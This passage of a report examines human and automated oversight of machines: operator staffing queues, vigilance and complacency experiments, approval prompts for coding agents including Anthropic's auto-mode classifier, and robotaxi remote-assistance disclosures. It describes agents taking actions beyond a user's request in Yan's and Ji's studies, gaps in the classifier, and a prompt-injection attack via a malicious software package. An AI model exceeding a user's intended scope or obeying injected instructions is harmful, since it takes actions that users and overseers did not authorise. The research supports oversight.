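Staffing needs are less clear when operators also have to watch the vehicles they are not helping. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at roadworks, discusses how many extra operators the other vehicles need when one person overseeing *N* vehicles has to take over one of them. Earlier researchers raised this question, and the answer could be as many as *N* − 1. If the other vehicles can wait safely and call for help, the queueing model applies and a few spare operators are enough.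 If someone has to watch each of them continuously, the vehicles cannot share operators, and the company needs roughly one person per vehicle whenever anything goes wrong.

### Where the assumptions fail

The twenty-robot calculation assumes that faults are independent, that the rates stay steady, that operators notice every request immediately and never tire, and that switching between robots takes no time.

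Sztrik's derivation assumes that a machine is equally likely to fail at any moment. *Machine-repairmen problem* explains that other patterns of running time give the same averages, provided the mean running time is the same. The pattern of repair times does matter, because a few very long interventions can hold up many machines even if most interventions are short.

The time an operator takes to switch between machines has a large effect on waits. If the operator needs an extra 30 seconds to get oriented each time, servicing time in the example rises by a quarter, from 2 minutes to 2.5, but the average wait nearly doubles, from 2.5 minutes to 4.8. Utilisation rises from 62% to 74%. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure switching time separately, because their software recorded which drone a person was working on but not when that person had understood the problem.

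Some teams organise the work to avoid switching. In *HELP* (2026), a method for training robots, two people typically supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots, resets their scenes and presses a key when one needs a takeover. A teleoperator sits in one place with a virtual-reality headset and guides the robots that need it. Short interventions would allow far more than six robots per person, but the floor operator has to keep watching because the robots do not always detect their own failures. The limit in that case is attention, which the utilisation formula does not include.

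Reported ratios can also reflect how many machines a team had. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of robot arms, one operator supervised three robot cells at once and spent about ten seconds resetting and scoring each trial. There were only three cells, so the ratio doesn't show how many the operator could have managed.

Fatigue is harder to model. The operator in the table works at the same speed at 38% utilisation as at 99%, and in the eighth hour as in the first. The 70% threshold is one crude correction for overload. An operator with almost nothing to do may also be slow to notice a request, as Bainbridge's argument about monitoring would suggest. Waiting time could therefore rise under very light loads as well as heavy ones, although the model predicts that it always falls as the load gets lighter.

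### Requests with a shared cause

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that robots need help independently of one another. Suppose a change in the lighting or a faulty software update affects all twenty robots at once, and each now needs help ten times per running hour instead of once. The operator can still clear only 30 requests an hour, so only about three robots can run on average. Of the other seventeen, one is being served and sixteen are waiting, and the average wait is 32 minutes.

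The fleet starts with about 18 robots running and making more than 180 requests an hour in total, but only about five are still running after 12 minutes. If the cause disappears after 20 minutes, the operator needs most of the following hour to bring the fleet back to normal, because the robots already restarted keep making ordinary requests. Waymo had this kind of backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

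The overload could be worse than in this model. The robots stop when they need help, so the seventeen stopped robots add no further requests to the queue. If they could keep running and sending requests, as equipment in a chemical plant may keep setting off alarms, there would be 200 requests an hour and the backlog would grow by 170 an hour.

Hiring more operators helps only up to a point. With one operator per robot, no robot would wait for an operator, but each would still need two minutes of help after every six minutes of running. On average, only fifteen of the twenty robots would be running, fewer than a single operator kept running before the fault.

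Sharing a queue does not solve the problem either. If the fault strikes all 80 robots in the larger fleet, its four operators can keep only 12 running, the same number as with separate groups. If it strikes just 20, about seven of them would be running with a shared queue, instead of three with separate groups, but the healthy robots would also wait around nine minutes for help. In total, about 57 robots would be running, compared with 59 under separate groups.

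In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many remote operators driverless cars would need if requests for help came in batches. They had in mind a car that expects trouble, simulates many possible scenes and sends them all to different people at once, but they note that bursts of requests or groups of cars travelling together could also produce batches. In their model, doubling how often batches arrive less than doubles the number of operators needed. For example, vehicles in Los Angeles drive about 2.1 times as far in a year as those in Minneapolis but would need only 1.8 times as many operators. Doubling the size of each batch, however, doubles the number of operators.

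A planner who knows only the average number of requests will therefore hire too few people. Suppose a centre receives 300 two-minute requests an hour, enough to keep ten operators busy on average. If the requests arrive independently and nobody has to wait, the number of busy operators has a standard deviation of about 3. If they arrive in batches of 20, fifteen times an hour, the average is still ten but the standard deviation is about 10. Staffing for two standard deviations above the average takes 17 operators when requests arrive independently and 31 when they arrive in batches. Daw and colleagues warn that such approximations are rough when batches are rare, which is also when a planner is most likely to overlook the batches.

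Learned models give machines a new shared cause of failure. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots pool their experience to train one policy, the model that chooses their actions, and all of them then receive the updated policy. This raised the success rate on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%, which greatly reduces the rate of requests in the queueing model. But the robots also share the policy's remaining mistakes. If a supplier changes the shape of the box, all 96 may start failing at the same time, whereas worn grippers would fail one by one.

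Requests with the same cause may have the same answer. An operator who could apply one answer to all seventeen stopped robots would clear the queue in two minutes instead of 34, but if that answer were wrong, all seventeen would act on it.

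## Experiments on people who monitor and approve automated actions

Cummings and Mitchell's drone study showed that people overlook machines that need attention, but staffing calculations assume that operators notice every request and answer it correctly. Since the 1940s, researchers have measured how often people catch errors when their job is to watch a display or approve an automated system's actions. Catch rates range from about 5% to over 80%. Much of the difference seems to come from how rare the errors are and what else the person has to do at the time.

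### Watching for rare signals

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test in which British military personnel watched a device resembling a clock. Its pointer normally moved one step at a time but occasionally jumped two, and the participants had to report the double steps. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they detected and the longer they took to detect them. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped, and amphetamines helped for a short while.

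A later experiment found a similar decline with a display more like an air traffic controller's. Twenty-six men and 26 women each watched a screen with 16 targets for two hours. Ten times every half hour, the letters and numbers on the screen changed in a specified way, and participants took significantly longer to notice the change as the session went on.

These participants had no automated help and no other tasks, whereas an operator usually supervises a system that detects most problems by itself, and often has other work.

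### Missed failures under steady automation

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. Each person used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. The computer did the third task, watching four gauges and resetting any pointer that strayed from its normal range. If the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

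Sixteen pointers strayed in each ten-minute block. In the constant group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half of the people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. In the alternating group, it switched between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. People in the alternating group soon caught more than 80% of the failures that the computer missed, while those in the constant group caught far fewer. After 100 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic detection. The constant group then improved, but still did not reach the alternating group's level.

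Both groups had the same average number of failures to catch, 4.5 per block, so the amount of practice cannot explain the gap. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose computer missed two. But so few people were tested at each constant rate that the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. If so, complacency comes from predictability as well as from high reliability.

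The experimenters told both groups to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, so the instructions alone do not explain why the constant group caught fewer failures. The alternating group did just as well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so its members did not catch more failures by neglecting their other work.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with the same three tasks and 40 people, who each completed four 30-minute sessions. The gap between constant and alternating automation appeared after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the computer was.

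This last result differs from Mackworth's, since his participants also had only one task and still got worse. The difference may be due to the signals, because Mackworth's double step was over at once, while a straying pointer stayed out of range for up to ten seconds. In the flight simulation, at least, people missed failures because they had divided their attention. An operator who reads approval prompts while writing an email is therefore more at risk of complacency than one with nothing else to do, though the second operator may still get worse over time, as Mackworth's participants did.

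### How reliable an aid must be

An unreliable aid can make people perform worse than they would have without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold at a reliability of about 75%, drawing partly on work that Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon published in 2007. Below that level, people may keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it. When the aid is more accurate than the person, it improves the combined result, but usually by less than if the person had followed it every time.

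The same threshold is often expressed as a *d*′ ("d-prime") of 1.35. This quantity measures how well an observer can tell signals from noise. If signals are as common as non-signals and the observer does not favour either answer, the share of correct answers is

share correct = Φ(d′/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A *d*′ of 1.35 gives 75% and a *d*′ of 3 gives 93%.

People also make poor use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had to decide whether a signal was present, and an aid with a *d*′ of 3 gave them a judgement and a level of certainty. The experimenters compared the participants' performance with the predictions of several models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. Performance was close to the predictions of the least efficient models, and participants used the aid much less efficiently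 than pairs of people use each other's advice.

People rely too much on some aids and too little on others, probably because their reliance depends on how busy they are as well as on how accurate the aid is. Someone who has to examine every case anyway can overrule the aid with little extra effort, while someone with a second task may follow it because checking takes attention away from that task. Obvious errors also affect how much people rely on an aid.

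The 75% reliability threshold is a poor guide to alarms for rare events, because even an aid with 93% reliability can give warnings that are mostly false. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and an aid with a *d*′ of 3 that does not favour either answer checks 100,000 commands. It flags about 93 of the 100 dangerous commands, but also about 6,700 harmless ones. Only 1.4% of its warnings are correct, so an operator who dismissed them all would be right almost every time but would miss every dangerous command the aid had found.

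### More automation and recovery from failure

In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse.

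More automation went with better routine performance when the automation worked (average correlation +0.51), but with worse performance after it had broken down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It also went with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29), although the results varied between experiments, and two found the opposite.

The trade-off was steepest where the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action, the second and third of the four functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's framework. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, though the recovery figure appears to come from only two of the six. Because the method uses ranks, the correlations show only the direction of an effect, not its size. An experiment with two versions contributes −1 if the more automated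 one led to significantly worse recovery, whether people took a second longer or lost control completely.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pooled experiments reveal little about professionals. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students, and the results of those four were inconsistent. More automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, had no effect for air traffic controllers or for military personnel in a futuristic simulation, and worsened it for military personnel working outside their expertise. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery from a failure, and it found that more automation had no effect.

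Jamieson and Skraaning ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not affect the operators' routine performance, and it increased their awareness of the situation. A single experiment cannot overturn the pooled result, but this one suggests that the loss of awareness depends on the person and the display. The evidence that automation hurts recovery comes almost entirely from people who had only just learned the task.

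### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent that shows an approval prompt has already selected an action, so it is past the boundary where the 2014 meta-analysis found the steepest trade-off. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published the largest experiment on such prompts in August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most of them with an automated check called auto mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user.

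According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

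The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both auto mode and the testers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, so the commands that got past auto mode may also have been harder for people to recognise.

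Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate did not change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that repeated exposure to browser warnings similarly reduces attention. Claude Code users also approve nearly all prompts in ordinary work.

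However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people at different times. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. People who got through 50 prompts may have been working faster than the rest, so some might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

The 13.6% figure is statistically precise, since with 1,053 people chance would move it by only about two percentage points. It is less certain that the figure applies to real work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product in support of a decision to promote it, and could easily have judged as "clearly dangerous" the same commands it had designed its check to stop.

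The experiment also compares people and auto mode only on the share of dangerous commands they blocked. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, so the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocks also matters. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic had previously put this share at 0.4% in ordinary traffic.

When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed most of the actions that went too far and stopped many that were acceptable. They do not think this contradicts Anthropic's results, because the tasks were so different. In their scenarios the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, as when someone asks an agent to clean up old files without saying which ones. Whether an action is dangerous then depends on what the user meant, which may not be clear from the text of a command.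 More than a third of the actions were edits to files within the project, which auto mode did not check. Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so auto mode may do better now.

Together, the two tests suggest that auto mode is good at recognising commands that would look dangerous to almost anyone, but much worse at judging whether an action exceeds what the user wanted. Ji and colleagues did not test people, so their results cannot show whether a human reviewer would have done better on ambiguous requests.

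A third experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), comes closer to answering that. Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money, and seven of these went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, while an automated reviewer blocked about 54%. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a gap of that size, but the automated reviewer clearly did not have the huge advantage that auto mode had in Anthropic's study.

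Yan's participants blocked more than four times as large a share of bad actions as Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 actions to review, more than a third of them bad, whereas a tester might see dozens of harmless prompts and a single dangerous one. Yan's participants also read descriptions of everyday actions rather than computer commands. The comparison cannot show how much each difference mattered, but it is a good reason not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human attention.

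In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Anthropic reports that an outside company ran 720 such attacks against its latest models in auto mode and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to download a second package before running its tests. He would rather keep agents away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

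Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though people in one study missed 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes more sense if an engineer reviewing one important change pays more attention than a tester answering a fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

### Errors that look like success

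Users have to check an agent's code as well as its commands, because an agent that runs nothing dangerous can still write code that does the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant experienced three conditions, in which the agent wrote correct code, defective code that passed the automated tests, or defective code that failed them.

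Participants readily identified the faulty code when the tests failed, but often missed the defect when the tests passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. The experimenters also recorded where participants looked and what they clicked, and concluded that someone can be busy checking without examining the part that matters.

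This makes the failed test resemble an alarm, and it works well. Defects that trigger no alarm are the problem, because the participants had little reason to suspect that anything was wrong. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several had noticed their own lack of care only after something visibly went wrong, and one said that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it". Other interviewees had deliberately chosen not to check work of little importance, so not every unchecked output is a lapse of attention. Skipping such work is a sensible way to save time if they judge its importance correctly.

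### When stepping in helps

Operators can also intervene when they should have left the machine alone. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Five had substantial experience with robots or the simulator, 11 had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and 11 were novices. The robot was supposed to cover as much ground as possible, and each person could intervene once per tunnel system by giving it a point to travel to.

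Jiang and colleagues had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so all participants saw the same run until they intervened. On three maps the robot eventually got stuck, for example in a narrow tunnel or near an obstacle after failing to climb a slope. On the fourth, it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it had not. After each intervention, the researchers continued the simulation and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered on its own.

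The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, and some of their interventions reduced coverage. Novices tended to step in as soon as the robot stalled or approached an obstacle, while more experienced people gave it time to recover by itself. Experts also pointed the robot away from trouble, but the others sometimes caused detours or directed it back into the narrow tunnel.

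On the map with the wrong turn, the robot did better without human help. It made its mistake late in the run, and only a few people recognised and corrected it. Most had presumably used their one intervention on something that was not a problem.

Confidence was a poor guide to ability. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced people 6.8 and the intermediate group only 4.2, even though intermediates' interventions helped and novices' did not. Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, which would spare novices from judging when to intervene. But a robot can ask only if it detects a problem, and this one had no sign of a problem when it took the wrong tunnel.

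The results for experts come from only five people. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's four runs as coming from four different people, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. The limit of one intervention per map probably penalised people who stepped in early, because they could not correct a bad choice. Novices might have improved the robot's coverage if they had been able to try again.

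### What short experiments leave out

All of these experiments lasted hours at most, while operators do the same job for months or years. The difference matters most for rare faults. If an operator reviews 100 actions a day and one in 5,000 is dangerous, the operator sees a dangerous action about once every 50 working days. An experiment with this rate would need thousands of hours to collect a useful number of cases. Experimenters therefore make faults much more common, which probably keeps participants more alert than they would be at work. Parasuraman and colleagues warned in 1992 that complacency could limit performance even if automation was 99% reliable or better, but the automation in their own simulation was at most 87.5% reliable.

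Other differences suggest that operators would do better at work than participants do in experiments. An experienced operator knows which faults a plant usually has and what they look like, whereas participants in the flight simulation had practised for ten minutes. Operators are also responsible for the result, so someone who approves a command on a company's live database has a reason to read it that a paid tester does not. It is therefore unclear whether laboratory experiments overestimate or underestimate how well people do this work.

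The gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted is even harder to study this way, because it takes much longer than an afternoon. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were getting rusty from letting AI write everything. An experiment would have to follow such people for months and compare them with similar programmers who kept writing their own code.

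Experiments isolate causes better than workplace records do. Because the experimenters in the flight simulation changed only how steady the automation was, they could show that steady automation led people to miss failures. Workplace records cover longer periods and real consequences, but they rarely allow such a clean comparison and usually omit errors that nobody noticed.

### Remedies

Yan also tested a way to reduce careless approvals by asking people for fewer approvals. Before the simulated day began, a third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. These rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9.

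But people with rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the request, about 20 percentage points less than people asked to approve every action. The rules themselves accounted for only a small part of the problem. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the unwanted actions still came to them for a decision, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Perhaps setting rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's experiment does not establish the reason. The rules also did not reliably save time once setup was included.

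Fewer prompts therefore did not make people read the remaining ones more carefully. But the reduction was modest, and people might pay more attention if prompts became very rare. Researchers could test this with auto mode, which returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The prompts that follow would reach users who had seen few others and had some reason to be suspicious.

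Another possible remedy is to plant test faults so that operators expect to find something. Anthropic planted a dangerous command only to measure attention, and each tester saw just one, so the experiment could not show whether people would become more careful if they knew that others might follow. The flight simulation gives some indirect support for varying the rate of planted faults. People stayed alert when the computer's failure rate kept changing, but not when it missed seven faults in every block, so test faults planted at a constant rate might soon lose their effect.

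Parasuraman and colleagues also tested a form of practice in a separate experiment in their 1992 report. Eighteen people had one of the three flight tasks automated for ten minutes, then did it by hand, and repeated this cycle four times. Six others had no automation. The people with automation did better at some of their remaining tasks, although the benefit faded as they gained experience, and their performance did not drop when they took the automated task back. This is encouraging for systems that regularly return work to the operator. But ten minutes is too short for a skill to fade, so the result does not test Bainbridge's proposal for a period of manual control in every shift.

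Other researchers have found that experiencing a failure during training affects how people later work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training.

Mackworth's shorter watches and breaks are among the few remedies with direct experimental support, though he tested them on people looking for double steps rather than reviewing an agent's plans. They would be easy to try with approval prompts, for example by limiting how many one person handles in a row.

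Some proposals aim to rely less on the operator's attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, and that permissions should depend on the risk of each action. It also recommends checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's mistakes instead of having to catch every one beforehand. It leaves testing these ideas to future studies. Checkpoints would be most useful for silent defects, which people may discover only days later, but undoing the agent's work could not take back a password it had already sent to someone else.

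## Intervention records from robotaxis, delivery robots and factory robots

Companies that run robots every day collect far more data on interventions than any laboratory experiment, but they publish very little of it. The fullest public account of the people who remotely assist robotaxis comes from letters that seven companies wrote in February and March 2026, after US Senator Edward Markey asked about their remote staff. All seven described the work, but none disclosed how often staff have to intervene.

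### From the car to a person and back

In these fleets, operators mostly wait for a vehicle to send a request. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

Waymo described the process most fully in its reply to Markey. The car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed alone. The request goes to an available agent who has passed a certification test for that type of request. The agent answers, and the software decides whether to use the advice. The agent then returns to a common pool and waits for the next car. Waymo says a car gets an answer within seconds, on average.

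Some requests have nothing to do with driving. An agent may have to check whether the cabin is empty or clean. After a collision, a more experienced team based in the United States deals with the police, the passengers and the tow truck.

Waymo's common pool corresponds to the shared queue in the machine interference model, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, manages its queue largely in line with that model. Zoox told Markey that it monitors operators' utilisation in real time. If utilisation gets too high, Zoox moves requests to another centre, brings in more operators or makes fewer robotaxis available. Making fewer robotaxis available keeps waits for an operator short but reduces the number of rides Zoox can provide.

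The companies set different working hours for similar jobs. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps its operators' shifts under eight hours and gives them a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Mackworth's experiments suggest that May Mobility's schedule would be better for anyone who had to watch a screen continuously. It is less clear how much they apply to operators who wait for a request, since the request itself draws their attention.

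### Tesla's remote driving

Six of the seven companies said that their operators do not drive the vehicles. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move out of the lane at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla is the exception. Its operators can give advice, change the car's path, nudge the car a short distance, reboot its systems or unlock its doors. Tesla told Markey that operators may take direct control if none of this works. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets an operator move a badly placed car without waiting for a crew or the emergency services.

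A remote operator can free a stuck car by driving it, even if its software would reject every suggestion the operator made. But the software filters out fewer of the operator's mistakes during remote driving, and Tesla's crash records include some of these mistakes.

In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi in Austin would not move forward, so its safety monitor asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, another operator took over after a request for navigational help and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) counts a crash in Houston as the third involving a remote operator, because Tesla listed one as the driver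 in its report to the federal government.

In total, three of the 22 incidents that Tesla had reported for its automated driving system were crashes under remote driving. This is a large share for something Tesla says it does only in rare cases, but operators take over where the software has already failed, so they drive in unusually difficult places. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate, because the company has not disclosed how many times its operators have driven. The 10 mph limit probably made the crashes less severe.

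### A ceiling on Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo did publish enough about its staffing to put an upper limit on the help its cars receive. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. A week has 168 hours, so

70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week,

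or 705,600 agent-minutes. If agents had spent every minute of their shifts answering requests, each ride would have received

705,600 / 400,000 ≈ 1.8 agent-minutes.

By the same figures, each mile takes at most 11 seconds of an agent's time. At $30 an hour, 1.8 minutes of that time costs about 88 cents. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where pay is probably lower.

The true average must be lower than 1.8 minutes per ride. Agents who answer within seconds must spend part of each shift waiting, because requests would queue for a long time if every agent were always busy. If agents were busy half the time, the average would be 53 seconds per ride. Some of that time goes to cabin checks and the aftermath of collisions, and Waymo provided somewhat more than 400,000 rides, which also lowers the average. The calculation leaves out the staff who talk to passengers and the crews who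 go to the car.

This ceiling combines the number of interventions with the time each one takes, so it does not give an intervention rate. An average of 53 seconds per ride could mean five answers of about ten seconds on every ride, or one intervention of nearly nine minutes on every tenth ride. The first pattern would suggest a car that constantly needs brief help, and the second a car that rarely needs help but needs a lot when it does. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, which makes the second pattern unlikely, but a ride could still usually have several such exchanges or none.

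Waymo had about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty, but some were parked or charging. If the cars averaged 20 km/h, about 1,900 were running at any moment, or 27 per agent. Agents could then have given each running car at most 2.2 minutes per hour on average.

Later reports have not updated the number of agents. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reported that the fleet had grown to over 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, but it still used the February figure of 70 agents. It described 70 as the number Waymo employs, when it is the number on duty at one time. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock would have required at least 294 people working 40 hours a week. The ratio of 54 cars per agent implied by these figures is not a reliable current estimate, because it divides the September fleet by the February number of agents.

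### Seven refusals

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. Those two numbers would have come close to an intervention rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, states that all seven companies declined to give them.

Most of the companies cited commercial secrecy. Waymo argued that the figures would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans, and Tesla called such information a trade secret. Nuro added that disclosing details of its operations could create security weaknesses. Aurora replied only that the frequency varies.

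Two of the companies also argued that the numbers would mislead people. May Mobility said its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that no standard definition exists, so outsiders could not compare companies. Waymo considers the raw number of requests irrelevant to its software's performance, because the software resolves most of them before an agent answers.

May Mobility is right about comparisons, but a company could publish its own definition so that readers could follow its rate over time. Waymo's objection applies to the number of requests, but not to the second number Markey wanted, which would have excluded requests the car resolved alone. The companies probably have the data. Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time, May Mobility searches a database of its operators' interactions, and Motional, another robotaxi company, measures how long its staff take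 to connect and resolve a request.

Markey's office suspects that the secrecy hides how heavily the cars depend on people. Missy Cummings, the engineering professor who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, told Wired that companies keep these operations quiet because openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism.

The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but secrecy is weak evidence for it. A company with a much lower intervention rate than its rivals would also have a reason to hide the figure, since it would reveal how cheaply the company could expand. The staffing ceiling rules out the critics' most extreme claim about Waymo, that a person steers each car or watches it throughout the trip, but still allows for several brief requests for help per ride.

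Waymo told Markey that its requests per mile have fallen "materially" and that requests grow more slowly than mileage. The total number of requests may still be rising.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. These shares do not show how often remote interactions happened, but they can give a rough idea of how the rate changed. Suppose a fleet once needed 100 interventions over a given distance, 90 of them for obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same and now make up 94% of the total, the total has fallen to about 11. If the other kinds became more common, as they might when a company moves to busier streets, the total fell by less or even rose.

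The companies were more open about delay. The table shows the one-way signal delays between vehicle and operator that they reported to Markey, in milliseconds.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | not published |
| Nuro | 200 | not published |
| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | not published |
| Zoox | not published | 333 |
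| Aurora | not published | not published |
| Tesla | not published | not published |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The office treats the variation in delays shown in the table as a safety concern for the whole industry. But an extra fifth of a second makes little difference when a car is stationary, provided that the software detects any change in the scene. Every company promised that its software would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

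Delay matters most at Tesla because it is the only company whose operators drive the vehicles, but Tesla gave no figure for it. At 10 mph, a delay of 300 milliseconds in each direction would let a car travel 2.7 metres, more than enough to reach a kerb, before even an instant response from the operator reached it.

### California's disengagement reports

Before these letters, journalists and researchers often used California's disengagement reports to compare companies. From 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to report each year how often their test vehicles "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the automated driving mode switched off because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over at once.

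The disengagement reports were a poor basis for ranking companies by test miles per disengagement. A company looked worse if it told its drivers to take over at the first doubt rather than wait, and better if it tested on quiet suburban roads rather than in a city centre. The California DMV noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that it did not intend the reports for comparing companies.

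The reports also included a shrinking share of the driving. Companies had to file them for vehicles under testing permits but not for those under deployment permits, which cover commercial service. The last annual set included a little over nine million test miles, roughly the distance Waymo's fleet was driving every two weeks by February 2026.

More fundamentally, disengagement counts missed most of what operators do when a car has no test driver. A remote agent who answers a question does not switch off the automated driving mode, so a robotaxi could have sent a request on every block without recording a disengagement. The measure suited cars with a test driver behind the wheel, whose main intervention is to take control.

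New rules that the state approved on 28 April 2026 ended these reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explained that disengagement counts included routine and precautionary actions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Outside commenters suggested replacing them with a count of system failures, complaining that the old rule produced burdensome reports of harmless events.

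### What companies must report in California now

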